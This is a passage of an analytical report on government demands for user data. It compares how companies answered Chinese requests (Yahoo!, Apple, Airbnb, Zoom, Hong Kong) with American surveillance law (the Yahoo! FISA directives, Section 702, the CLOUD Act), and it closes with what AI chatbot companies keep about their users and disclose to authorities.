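Figures for individual accounts are harder to use because one large fraud inquiry can cover thousands of accounts. China's 25 requests in the first half of 2019 covered nearly 15,700 accounts, according to TechNode (2020), and 32 requests in late 2015 covered 6,724, according to 9to5Mac. A request can name several accounts, so the 293 requests that got content in late 2025 may have covered more than 293 people.

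Many of these people were presumably suspects or victims in ordinary criminal cases. iClarified's *Apple Launches Updated Transparency Report Webpage* shows that Apple attributed the large number of devices named in Chinese police requests in early 2018 to insurance fraud and stolen phones. More recently, Apple has also cited tax investigations. It gives these explanations only for device requests, which mostly seek customer and purchase details. Apple gives no reason for account requests, which are the ones that can expose what someone wrote, and does not sort them by offence, so readers cannot tell a subversion case from a theft.

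Apple also changed how it describes its rules. In its report for late 2017, Apple wrote, "Any government agency seeking customer content from Apple must obtain a search warrant". The report for late 2025 limits this requirement to American agencies, and foreign requests for content need only "comply with applicable laws". The new wording is more accurate, because a Chinese evidence-collection notice is not a search warrant. In the earlier report, Apple also promised to give "the narrowest possible set of data" in response to a valid request, but the same passage in the later report omits that phrase.

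Apple sometimes challenges or rejects requests from mainland China, as it did with 11 of the 104 it received in the first half of 2023. By late 2025 it was challenging fewer than 1% of them, compared with 13% of requests worldwide. A low rate does not prove that Apple has given in, since it challenged an even smaller share of its 3,296 British account requests. But it gave the British police content in only two of those cases, so an unchallenged British request usually exposed much less than a Chinese one. Apple objects to requests on the grounds that they are unclear, too broad, or have no valid legal basis, but similar checks at Yahoo! did not help Shi.

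Chinese customers now have one way to keep some files from Apple, GCBD and the police. The contract offers Advanced Data Protection, a setting that keeps the keys to backups, photos, notes and some other files only on the customer's own devices. Customers have to find the setting and turn it on.

### LinkedIn and Airbnb

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, opened a Chinese version in 2014 with two local investment firms as partners. It accepted censorship as a condition of entry, and in 2021 it notified several foreign journalists and academics that their profiles would no longer be visible in China. That October, LinkedIn announced that it would close the Chinese version, citing a harder operating environment and greater compliance requirements. It then launched a jobs-only replacement, which it shut in August 2023.

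None of the publicised Chinese prosecutions of dissidents depended on LinkedIn data. Because the company had a joint venture and staff in China for nine years, this is some evidence, though weak, that it could protect user data there. LinkedIn profiles are mostly public, so the police could read them without asking the company. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law also took effect only in the autumn of 2021, and the only LinkedIn service that operated under them for long was the jobs-only replacement for the original site.

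Airbnb, the home-rental service, had less choice. Chinese hotels must register their guests with the police, and Airbnb treated itself as subject to similar rules. It set up a separate Chinese company in 2016 to hold data on its business there. In March 2018 it told hosts that this company might give their information to government agencies without further notice.

Airbnb routinely gave Chinese authorities booking information, including information about foreign visitors, whereas police seeking data from an ordinary email service have to pick an account and issue a demand. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2020 that Sean Joyce, a former FBI deputy director whom Airbnb had hired as its chief trust officer, had resigned in 2019 over how much the company shared. Airbnb responded that it had been open with its users about the arrangement. It took down its mainland listings in July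 2022, when the pandemic had nearly ended foreign travel to China.

### Zoom and the employee in Zhejiang

In September 2019 China blocked Zoom, the American video-meeting service. Zoom said the authorities wanted it to name an employee who would handle police demands and to move its Chinese users' data from the United States to China. Zoom agreed to a plan along these lines, and the service came back that November.

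Xinjiang Jin, a Zoom employee in Zhejiang province, dealt with the Chinese security agencies for the company. On 18 December 2020, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged him with conspiring to harass people in the United States and to transfer their identifying information unlawfully. They alleged that he helped shut down at least four online meetings in May and June 2020 commemorating the 1989 crackdown. Most of the organisers and participants were in the United States. Jin and others allegedly opened accounts in false names and used them to make the hosts appear to support terrorism or distribute child abuse images, so that Zoom would have a reason to close the meetings.

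Prosecutors also alleged that he had given the authorities users' names, email addresses and IP addresses, including those of some people outside China. They alleged that police then pressured participants in China and the relatives of participants abroad. Zoom fired him and said he had shared a limited amount of user data, including data on fewer than ten people outside China.

No court has tested these allegations, because Jin is in China, which does not extradite its citizens. Zoom's statement supports the central allegation, that he gave user data to the authorities. Zoom also admitted that it should not have closed the accounts of meeting hosts outside China. One of those accounts belonged to Humanitarian China, the group that later received what was left of Yahoo!'s fund for dissidents.

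Yahoo! China's customer care staff had searched a database in China for an account on their own site. Jin could affect meetings held on another continent, and through him so could the officers who instructed him. In his case, the location of the servers mattered less than which employees could act on the accounts. Whether he helped willingly also seems not to have mattered, because an employee in his position who wanted to refuse would have faced the same officers, with no more protection than Yahoo!'s lawyers had in Beijing.

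### Hong Kong after the 2020 security law

Until 2020, foreign platforms treated Hong Kong much as they treated democracies. Yahoo!'s policy there, for example, was to release emails only with a search warrant from a local court. The national security law that Beijing imposed on 30 June 2020 created crimes in the territory such as subversion and collusion with foreign forces, and was written to cover acts by anyone, anywhere in the world.

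Rules that took effect a week later set out the police powers in detail. The police can order a platform to remove a message or block access to it if the Secretary for Security approves. With a magistrate's warrant, they can require a service provider to hand over identification records or help decrypt data. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of HK$100,000, and its staff risk six months in prison. The rules also let the Chief Executive, who heads the Hong Kong government, authorise the interception of communications in security cases without a judge's approval.

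Within days, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Telegram said they had paused their responses to Hong Kong police requests for user data. Microsoft, LinkedIn and Zoom followed. Apple said it was assessing the law and that it already required content requests to go through mutual legal assistance with the United States, where the Department of Justice would review them.

In August 2020 Google also told the Hong Kong police to request user data through Hong Kong's mutual legal assistance agreement with the United States. Less than a week later, Hong Kong suspended the agreement in a dispute over extradition, so the procedure the companies were telling police to use was largely unavailable.

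Google made exceptions to the pause. It received 43 requests from the Hong Kong authorities in the second half of 2020 and supplied some data for three. It said one was an emergency involving a threat to life and the other two were human trafficking cases with magistrates' warrants. None concerned national security, and Google supplied no user content.

Apple received only eight account requests from Hong Kong in late 2017, eight in late 2020, nine in late 2024 and four in late 2025. It disclosed no content in any of those periods, but it gave non-content data in response to three of the four requests in late 2025.

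Other requests about Hong Kong customers have fallen sharply. The police made 611 requests about Apple devices in late 2017 and ten in late 2025. The security law may have contributed, but device requests also dropped from 1,036 to 257 in Singapore and from 241 to 5 in New Zealand, so the decline also had a more general cause.

Apple has shops and employees in both mainland China and Hong Kong, and Beijing has the final say over both places. According to its figures, Apple regularly hands over content on the mainland, where a state-linked company stores the files, but apparently not in Hong Kong, where that company has no role. However, Hong Kong's police have asked so rarely that Apple may never have had to refuse them anything important. No platform has publicly reported a prosecution of its Hong Kong staff for withholding user data.

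### Does a company always comply once China can reach it?

| Service | What China could reach | Demand | Response | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo! China email | Subsidiary, staff, servers, any keys | Records and emails in political cases | Supplied both | Police notices, verdicts, Yahoo!'s own account |
| Microsoft Hotmail | Joint venture, staff | User data | Refused | Unnamed insiders, through MacKinnon |
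| Gmail | Google's staff and search business | None known on the mainland | None known | Google's statements |
| TOM-Skype | Partner company, servers, keys | Filtering; any demand for logs unknown | Partner stored messages | Citizen Lab's discovery of open servers |
| Apple iCloud (mainland) | Subsidiary, staff, factories, host, servers, keys | 441 account requests in late 2025 | Content in 293 cases | Apple's reports, *The New York Times* |
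| LinkedIn | Joint venture, staff | Censorship; no known case over user data | Hid profiles | Notices to users |
| Airbnb | Subsidiary, staff, data on bookings | Guest records | Supplied them routinely | Airbnb's notices, *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Zoom | Staff, later servers | Closure of meetings, user data | Both, through an employee | US charges, Zoom's statement |
| Google and Apple in Hong Kong | Offices, staff | Account data | Little or no content | Their transparency reports |

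Foreign companies with a presence in China do not always do what China asks, though people who follow these cases often conclude that they do. Microsoft had a presence there and reportedly refused, Google answered only three Hong Kong requests in the six months after the security law, and Apple turns down a few mainland requests in most periods.

It holds up much better as a claim about data. Wherever someone in mainland China could retrieve readable user data, the authorities seem to have been able to get it: from Yahoo!'s customer care staff, Apple's host, Airbnb's Chinese company and Jin. The Skype logs are a possible exception only because nobody knows whether the police wanted them. When a company is known to have resisted, the content was abroad and the local office apparently couldn't open it.

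This short list is biased toward cases that outsiders could discover. Yahoo!'s part in Shi's case became public because the court named the company and someone obtained the verdict. TOM Online's misconfigured servers exposed its conduct. Jin's conduct surfaced because American prosecutors looked into meetings that mostly involved people in the United States. A foreign company that had complied in a dozen political cases would still have a clean record in this table if no leaked judgment had named it.

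Secrecy law also hides refusals, and the table's only refusal on the mainland became public through anonymous sources. The table probably misses more compliance than resistance, because the laws punish only resistance, but there is no way to measure how much of either is missing.

Political cases are overrepresented in the public record because human rights groups publicise the prosecution of dissidents but rarely that of ordinary criminals. All four of the known Yahoo! cases were political. But the hundreds of requests Apple received in six months suggest that Yahoo!'s Beijing office, which ran a popular email service for years, answered many more than four demands, and many of the others may have concerned ordinary crime.

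## Do companies fare better under democratic governments?

Police in democracies demand user data too, and companies usually hand it over. Some people conclude that Yahoo! did in Beijing what it would have done anywhere, and that Shi's case therefore shows little about China in particular. Yahoo!'s response to secret demands from American intelligence agencies is a good test of this. The company fought one in 2007 and 2008 and lost, and in 2015 it reportedly obeyed a much broader one without going to court.

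### The demand Yahoo! fought

The Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007, let two senior officials issue directives requiring communications companies to help monitor people believed to be outside the United States, without a warrant for each person. The government served directives on Yahoo! on 8 November 2007, two days after a House committee had questioned Jerry Yang and Michael Callahan about Shi. Yahoo!'s outside lawyer refused in writing the same day. The hearing probably did not cause the refusal, because Yahoo! had indicated in earlier talks that it would want a court order, according to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2014), a Justice Department official's sworn timeline.

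The lawyer argued in the letter that the directives could collect Americans' communications, and that a judge would review only part of the paperwork, possibly after the surveillance had begun. The lawyer's more self-interested reason was that a court order would protect Yahoo! from lawsuits like those customers had already brought against phone companies over other surveillance. The act's legal immunity for companies was due to expire in February 2008. American law thus gave Yahoo! a reason to insist on a judge's review, whereas in Beijing its insistence on paperwork had produced only a notice that the State Security Bureau issued itself.

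The government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to compel Yahoo! to comply. The court did so on 25 April 2008 in a 98-page opinion. Yahoo!'s lawyer could read a redacted copy at the Justice Department, but officials told him not to take notes on page 70, which dealt with the kind of help Yahoo! would have to give.

Yahoo! still refused, and asked to wait until its appeal was over. The Department of Justice responded with the *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014), declassified six years after the event, which sought a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. NZ Herald calculated that the total would have equalled Yahoo!'s entire 2008 revenue of $7.2 billion by the end of the twelfth week. The fines in Chinese law for refusing the police are tiny by comparison, but the American motion sought money from the company and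 did not threaten any employee.

The court refused to let Yahoo! delay compliance, so the company began to comply. On 22 August 2008 a review court ruled against Yahoo!, in an opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *In re*. The judges agreed that a company could defend its customers' constitutional rights as well as its own. But they held that the government needs no warrant for foreign intelligence surveillance aimed at foreign powers or their agents abroad, as long as the surveillance is reasonable. They relied partly on classified safeguards that the government had not shown to Yahoo!.

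Yahoo!'s constitutional arguments addressed only the harm to Americans. Most of the people the government wanted to monitor were presumably foreigners, and nobody in the case argued on their behalf.

The court released a censored version of the opinion in January 2009, without Yahoo!'s name. The company could not reveal that it had resisted until 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led it to ask the court to unseal the case. It published about 1,500 pages in September 2014 and more in May 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. The Intercept (2014) cites a *Washington Post* report that the government had meanwhile used the ruling to press other companies to comply.

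### The demand Yahoo! obeyed

In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo! had secretly written a program in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for a set of characters chosen by American intelligence officials. The story, which Fortune ran as *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016), relied on two former employees and a third person who knew of the events. These sources said that Yahoo!'s chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and other executives decided not to fight the order, partly because they expected to lose.

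Mayer and the general counsel, Ron Bell, had the email engineers write the program without telling the company's security team. The team discovered it in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. The head of security, Alex Stamos, resigned and told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails.

Yahoo! called the report misleading and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This denial was weak because, by Reuters' account, Yahoo! had removed the program more than a year earlier, so the statement could be true even if the whole story was right. On 19 October Bell publicly asked the Director of National Intelligence to declassify the order, if there was one. He argued that Yahoo! could not legally admit it existed, the law firm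 King & Spalding reported.

The order reportedly came from the surveillance court under Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Title I requires the government to show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target is using the "facility" the government wants to monitor. A facility had usually meant a phone number or an email account. According to Fortune (2016), no one had publicly treated a whole email service as a facility before. Some specialists still thought the order was lawful, because courts had already allowed the government to search phone companies' network traffic by content.

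A law passed in June 2015 requires the government to declassify the court's significant opinions. EFF reported that the Justice Department maintained the law did not cover earlier opinions. The scanning had begun that spring, before the law passed. Officials told Reuters they were unlikely to release the order in the foreseeable future.

The American program was far worse in scale than anything known about Yahoo! in Beijing. The notice in Shi's case named one account, whereas the American program searched the mail of hundreds of millions of people, almost none of whom the government can have suspected of anything. Yahoo! also had less excuse for complying. Its lawyers in Beijing knew of no court that would hear an objection and worked within reach of the officers making the demand. Mayer had the right to object in court and a lawyer who had done so before. She may have been right that Yahoo!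 would lose, but some of her employees thought it could win.

The known consequences differ just as sharply. No one is publicly known to have been imprisoned because of the 2015 scanning, for political speech or anything else. This counts in the American government's favour, but the evidence is incomplete because Reuters could not establish whether Yahoo! had handed over any emails.

### ProtonMail and the French activist

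ProtonMail, a Swiss email service, advertised its privacy. Its website stated that by default it kept no IP logs that could be linked to an anonymous account. In 2021 French police were investigating climate activists who had occupied buildings in Paris, and wanted to know who was behind a ProtonMail address the group used. They could not give orders to a Swiss company, so they went through Europol to the Swiss authorities, who ordered ProtonMail to start logging that account. The company complied, and the French police obtained the activist's IP address.

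When this became public in September 2021, the company's founder, Andy Yen, said it had no legal means of resisting. The company removed the claim about IP logs from its home page and revised its privacy policy to warn that Swiss law could force it to log a user who broke that law.

The request to ProtonMail for a political activist's IP address closely resembled what the State Security Bureau wanted from Yahoo! China. ProtonMail's promise also failed in a similar way, because the phrase "by default" gave users about as little warning as Yahoo!'s "legal process" had. However, a second government had to agree before ProtonMail acted. Proton maintained that the Swiss authorities had checked whether the conduct was also an offence in Switzerland, a requirement that Woo had found in Hong Kong's rules on mutual legal assistance. The French inquiry concerned the occupation of buildings, not something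 the activist had written. Encryption also prevented ProtonMail from reading the emails, so their contents stayed out of the case file.

Proton could contest other demands, and by its own count it challenged 750 of the 3,572 Swiss orders it received in 2020. In October 2021, a Swiss court ruled in Proton's favour in a separate dispute, finding that email services did not have to store data for surveillance as telecommunications companies did.

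### American orders for data stored abroad

France needed Switzerland's help to get user data from ProtonMail, but the United States can often get such data without another country's help because so many of the world's largest internet companies are American.

In 2013 American investigators served a warrant on Microsoft for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored in Ireland. Congress settled the matter in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, before the Supreme Court could rule. A provider under American jurisdiction must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Under the act, investigators still normally need a warrant from a judge to obtain the content of emails.

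The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a judge to cancel or narrow an order if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and disclosure could break the law of a foreign country. This applies only to countries that have an agreement with the United States under the act. Britain and Australia have agreements in force, but France does not. A company holding a French customer's data could still ask an American judge to weigh the conflict under older legal principles, but the result would be less certain. The conflict arises because European data protection law restricts disclosures ordered by foreign courts outside an international agreement, much as China's Data Security Law does.

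On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that the American government would never obtain French citizens' data held by Microsoft without the French authorities' consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. He added that Microsoft examined each request and resisted those it considered unfounded.

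No honest executive of an American company could have answered differently. Microsoft can choose where to put its servers, but its parent company, head office and senior managers are in the United States, where the CLOUD Act can compel them to hand over data stored abroad. French law cannot remove the leverage this gives the United States over a French ministry's supplier.

### Section 702 in December 2026

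The law that replaced the Protect America Act in 2008 contained a more lasting version of the same power, Section 702 of FISA. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies order American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners outside the United States. The surveillance court approves the government's general procedures once a year but not the individual targets. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

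Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since Congress passed it, after the House failed to agree on an extension. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) linked the collapse in Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to temporarily run the intelligence director's office.

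The surveillance has continued anyway. The court had approved another year of it in March, and existing orders remain valid until they expire, in this case on 17 March 2027. Companies can still challenge a directive in the surveillance court, but they risk contempt if they refuse to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) cites a 2008 precedent in which the court held that directives to an unnamed company (Yahoo!) remained valid after the law behind them had expired.

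If Congress does nothing before March, the agencies will generally have to return to individual orders based on probable cause. In November the Attorney General and the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law, and leading Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew it this year. Its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November nobody had decided whether to include it.

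The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans' communications. The FBI counted 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Even the strictest proposal would not give a user in Paris or Taipei any more protection, because the warrant would protect only Americans.

### Five tests of a legal system

Nearly every state can compel companies to disclose user data, so it is more useful to compare the conditions each one sets. Five matter most to users: whether an independent judge approves the demand first, whether the company can contest it, whether the user finds out, whether anyone publishes figures on these demands, and what the state treats as a crime.

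| | Mainland China | US criminal cases | US Section 702 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge before disclosure | Not required | Normally for content; not always for names and IP addresses | Approves yearly procedures, not each target |
| Right to contest | No appeal that Yahoo! knew of | Yes, in court | Yes, in a secret court |
| Notice to the user | Not if it would reveal a secret | Allowed unless a legal order forbids it | No, unless prosecutors use the evidence against the person |
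| Published figures | From some companies | From many companies | Official totals; companies may give only broad ranges |
| What counts as a crime | Includes "inciting subversion" and leaking broadly defined secrets | Constitution protects political speech | No crime needed |

American criminal procedure does well on most of these tests. A judge would normally have to approve a demand for two months of Shi's emails. But investigators can get a customer's name, login times and IP addresses with a subpoena, which no judge has to approve beforehand. Most of what Yahoo! China is known to have told the police about Shi is information of this kind.

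A leak inquiry in Washington closely resembles Shi's case. In January 2021 the Justice Department obtained a court order requiring Google, which ran *The New York Times*' email system, to hand over the email logs of four *Times* reporters. Google objected that its contract required it to tell the newspaper. The department eventually let it inform a *Times* lawyer, but a gag order stopped him from telling the newsroom. In June the department dropped the demand without obtaining the logs, and the *Times* reported what had happened. The department then adopted rules against seizing reporters' records, which Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew in 2025.

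A judge had signed that order, so judicial approval alone did not protect the reporters. They benefited because Google had a contract it could enforce and lawyers who could argue without fear of arrest, and because a newspaper was free to report what had happened. The protection that followed was only a department policy, and it lasted less than four years.

Democracies also imprison people for leaking secrets. In 2018, a US court sentenced Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending a news site one classified report on Russian hacking. But she held a security clearance, and the report concerned a foreign intelligence operation. Shi leaked political instructions given to a newspaper, which would not be a crime in the United States, and Wang Xiaoning's case has no American equivalent.

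Section 702 offers much weaker protection. It requires no suspicion of a crime, because its purpose is to collect foreign intelligence, which can include information about another country's politics. A Chinese editor with access to secret party notices could lawfully be targeted today if he used an American email service, and he would almost certainly never learn of it. The company could contest the directive, but Yahoo! lost when it contested a similar one in 2007, even though it didn't defend foreigners' rights.

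### A difference of kind or of degree

The argument that the United States and China differ only in degree rests mostly on intelligence surveillance. In both countries, Yahoo! received a secret demand, believed it had to comply, and could not tell its users. Its American managers agreed to search far more people's accounts than its Beijing staff ever did. U.S. safeguards are also weakest for foreigners, who make up most of the world's internet users.

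The argument that democracies differ in kind rests on what people can do about a government demand after it is made. Yahoo! told the American government it would not comply and held out for six months, and nobody went to prison. It later got the record unsealed with help from the court that had ruled against it. In 2026 elected politicians let a major surveillance law lapse because they distrusted the people who would use it. Nothing comparable has happened in any of the known Chinese cases. The order for Shi's account became public through an overseas website.

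Democratic government makes a fundamental difference to someone whose supposed offence is political speech. A company in a democracy may give up the same login record, but prosecutors still need a crime to charge and a court willing to convict, and Shi's conduct would have given them neither. Democracy matters less to a foreigner under surveillance by its intelligence agencies, since he has few legal rights and no practical way to use them. His main protection is that he lives abroad, where the agency reading his email usually cannot arrest him, but he loses that protection if the agency shares what it finds with the government there.

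Companies gain less from democratic law than their users do. Yahoo! lost its challenge in Washington, as it would have in Beijing, but in Washington it could make the government argue for the data before Yahoo! handed it over. That advantage depends on a company being willing to use it, and as far as anyone has reported, Yahoo! was unwilling to do so in 2015.

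## What do AI companies keep about users, and what have governments obtained?

Yahoo! China could give the State Security Bureau only what it had on file about Shi Tao: his registration details, the times and IP addresses of his logins, and his emails. Chatbot companies keep the same kinds of data and much more, and police have started asking for it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, received about eleven times as many government requests in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2024. The numbers are still small for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

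### What a chatbot records

OpenAI keeps account data similar to what the order for Shi's account covered. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* lists a user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and purchase history. OpenAI also logs the IP address, date and time of each request. Shi had registered under another name, but a ChatGPT subscriber who pays by card would find it harder to hide their identity that way, because police can ask the bank who holds the card.

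The conversations have no real equivalent in Shi's case. He wrote his email for Hong Zhesheng to read, so it contained what he wanted Hong to know. People use chatbots to work out what they think, and to ask things they would be afraid or embarrassed to ask a person. If Shi had drafted his email with a chatbot's help, the log would have held his first version, any worries he raised about getting caught, and all of the chatbot's replies, even if he had never sent the email.

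The record includes material that the user never wrote. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated on 29 June 2026, lists chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the data that its Gemini chatbot generates. If the user leaves the memory feature on, Gemini may also use sensitive details from old chats to personalise new ones. Gemini's insights can be wrong, and a detective who reads one may not know how the software produced it.

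### What an agent adds

An AI agent carries out tasks for a user in other apps and on websites, so it needs access to them. Google's notice gives the most detailed public list of what this produces:

- On a phone, and with the user's permission, Gemini can collect call and message logs, contacts and whatever is on the screen.
- When it operates an Android app, it takes screenshots, which can include anything visible in the app. Trained reviewers look at these if the user has left a setting called Keep Activity on.
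- Gemini Spark, an agent still in beta, works through a browser on Google's computers. Google keeps page content from this browser and the cookies that log the user in to websites.
- Spark also saves files and code on a remote computer, and these can contain sensitive information from the user's connected accounts.
- Google collects the model's "thinking steps", a record of how it went about the task.

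Whoever holds the login cookies could, in principle, use them to open the user's accounts at other companies. Users can go to Spark's settings to delete the data from the remote browser and computer, but turning off Keep Activity or deleting their chats doesn't remove it.

Connecting an account from another company to a chatbot also puts data from that account in the AI company's logs. After Anthropic revised its privacy policy in July 2026, ThePrint reported that the company counts data its chatbot Claude pulls in from a connected service as part of the user's input. OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* warns that disconnecting an app stops future access but leaves the data in any conversation that used it. If Shi had connected his mailbox to an agent and asked it to find Hong's last message, an AI company would have held a copy of that message without Hong's knowledge.

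The Global Network Initiative, whose code of conduct Yahoo! helped to negotiate, discussed these risks with its members and outside experts in 2026. One speaker was Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports that he cautioned that governments can't necessarily get everything an agent sees. They can get only what the company keeps, and this is most useful if the company can link it to a particular user. Google, for example, saves a general area with a user's Gemini activity, rather than the phone's precise location. The area is larger than three square kilometres and has at least 1,000 users. But Google also saves the IP address, the kind of data the Beijing officers asked Yahoo! for.

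### How long the companies keep it

All three companies publish retention periods for consumer accounts. The table draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
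| After the user deletes a chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No single period given |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | 72 hours |
| Copies used to improve models | Chats already separated from the account can outlast deletion | Up to 5 years without identifying details, if the user allows training | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen, separated from the account |
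| Safety flags | Longer if security requires it | 2 years for the chat, 7 years for the score the software gave it | Longer if security requires it |
| Legal duties | Longer if the law requires it | Longer if the law requires it | Longer if the law requires it |

The bureau asked Yahoo! China for two months of Shi's emails. By default, Google keeps 18 months of a Gemini user's conversations, and OpenAI may have all of a ChatGPT user's conversations since they signed up.

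Deleting a chat reduces the data a company holds, but some can remain. If a ChatGPT user saves a file, such as a leaked document, to the service's library, it stays there after the user deletes the conversation about it. Anthropic can keep a chat for two years if its software flags the chat as breaking the company's rules, and flagged chats are often the ones an investigator would most want. Anthropic mentions no way for the user to shorten this period, even if the software flagged the chat by mistake.

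The copies that companies keep for training are less useful to police seeking a particular person's data, because they should not be stored under that person's name. But the text may still contain the name, and long conversations often reveal who is speaking.

American law also lets police ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, and renew the request for another 90. The company then keeps a copy even if the user deletes the original.

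### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 an American court suspended OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise because of a copyright lawsuit. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company and wanted to search users' conversations for evidence. On 13 May, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise ...", as quoted in *The Surveillance State*, a critique of the order by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman.

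The order covered ChatGPT's free and paid personal plans, its Team plan for small groups, and most software developers who used OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing their prompts. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company asked Wang to reconsider and then appealed, arguing that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its promises to users.

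The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI still held some conversations from April to September, but none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It said only a small legal and security team could see the stored conversations. The same court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

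Falcon Rappaport & Berkman described the order as creating an archive for mass surveillance. Wang rejected that description in a footnote, arguing that a court is not a law enforcement agency. She was right about the archive's purpose, but its existence is the larger problem for users. OpenAI said it could use the stored chats only for "meeting legal obligations", and a valid search warrant creates a legal obligation. No public case shows police obtaining any of these chats. Still, for more than four months, OpenAI could not keep its promise to erase conversations that users deleted.

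### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish transparency reports. Each cell in the table gives the number of requests received, followed by the number that led the company to disclose data.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Jul–Dec 2024 | 57 / 43 | 13 / 10 | 1 / 1 |
| OpenAI, Jul–Dec 2025 | 224 / 146 | 75 / 62 | 10 / 1 |
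| OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2026 | 620 received | 146 received | 28 received |
| Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Jul–Dec 2025 | 20 / 7 | 2 / 2 | 0 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which gives only the number of requests received. On a page updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic listed its report for late 2025 as the newest.

OpenAI usually discloses data when police request users' conversations. It did so for 77% of these content requests in late 2024 and 83% in late 2025. Over the same period, the share for non-content requests fell from 75% to 65%. OpenAI doesn't explain why the other requests produced no data. It may have rejected them or had no matching account.

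In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 requests from governments worldwide, covering 84 accounts, while Apple did so for 293 requests from mainland China alone. But OpenAI's total more than doubled in the next half-year. Riana Pfefferkorn, a surveillance law scholar at Stanford, had expected an increase. She wrote in October 2025 that once investigators learn that a company has useful data and responds to valid demands, other investigators make demands too. ChatGPT's growth probably also accounts for some of the increase.

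Unlike Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic don't break their figures down by country, so their reports don't show whether any government other than the American one has obtained a conversation, or whether China has ever asked for one. The reports also reveal little about demands from American intelligence agencies, because US law lets companies publish only broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 national security demands for the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which publishes its figure a year late, reported between 0 and 99 for 2024.

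The reports also omit conversations that police get without asking the company. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which a suspect gave officers his phone passcode, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. Opponents in private lawsuits can also obtain chats. A teenager who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction had to give the companies' lawyers his ChatGPT history, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). A *Washington Post* review cited in the same article found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, but many others presumably never became public.

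### What OpenAI requires from a government

OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests for user data took effect on 1 January. The company that must respond depends on where the user lives. OpenAI Ireland serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland under Irish law, and OpenAI OpCo, an American company, serves most others.

An American agency needs a subpoena or something stronger to get a user's name, payment details or other non-content data, and a warrant or its equivalent to get conversations. Irish authorities need an order approved by a judge for either kind of data. The formal rules therefore protect a European user's name and IP address slightly better than an American's.

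Other governments must normally use mutual legal assistance, or an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act. But the policy allows OpenAI to answer a foreign order directly in "some cases". The order must be one that would bind a company in the requesting country, and disclosure must be consistent with American law, international human rights norms and OpenAI's own terms. American companies generally can't give content directly to foreign police, so this exception probably matters most for names, login records and IP addresses, the kinds of records that were enough to link Shi's account to his newsroom.

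The Beijing State Security Bureau's notice would have passed the first of these tests, since Woo's experts considered such notices binding. The obstacle would have been the human-rights condition, which applies to every disclosure that OpenAI makes under legal process. An earlier version of the policy already included this condition (OpenAI, 2024).

It is hard to judge how much protection OpenAI's policy gives. Most human rights lawyers would say that jailing an editor for revealing censorship instructions violates freedom of expression. But the notice described a state secrets case, and international human rights law allows some limits on speech to protect national security. An OpenAI lawyer given that notice would have had to find out what the editor was accused of doing, which Yahoo! maintained it could not do. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether to refuse a request on human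 rights grounds, or how, and OpenAI's reports don't count such refusals.

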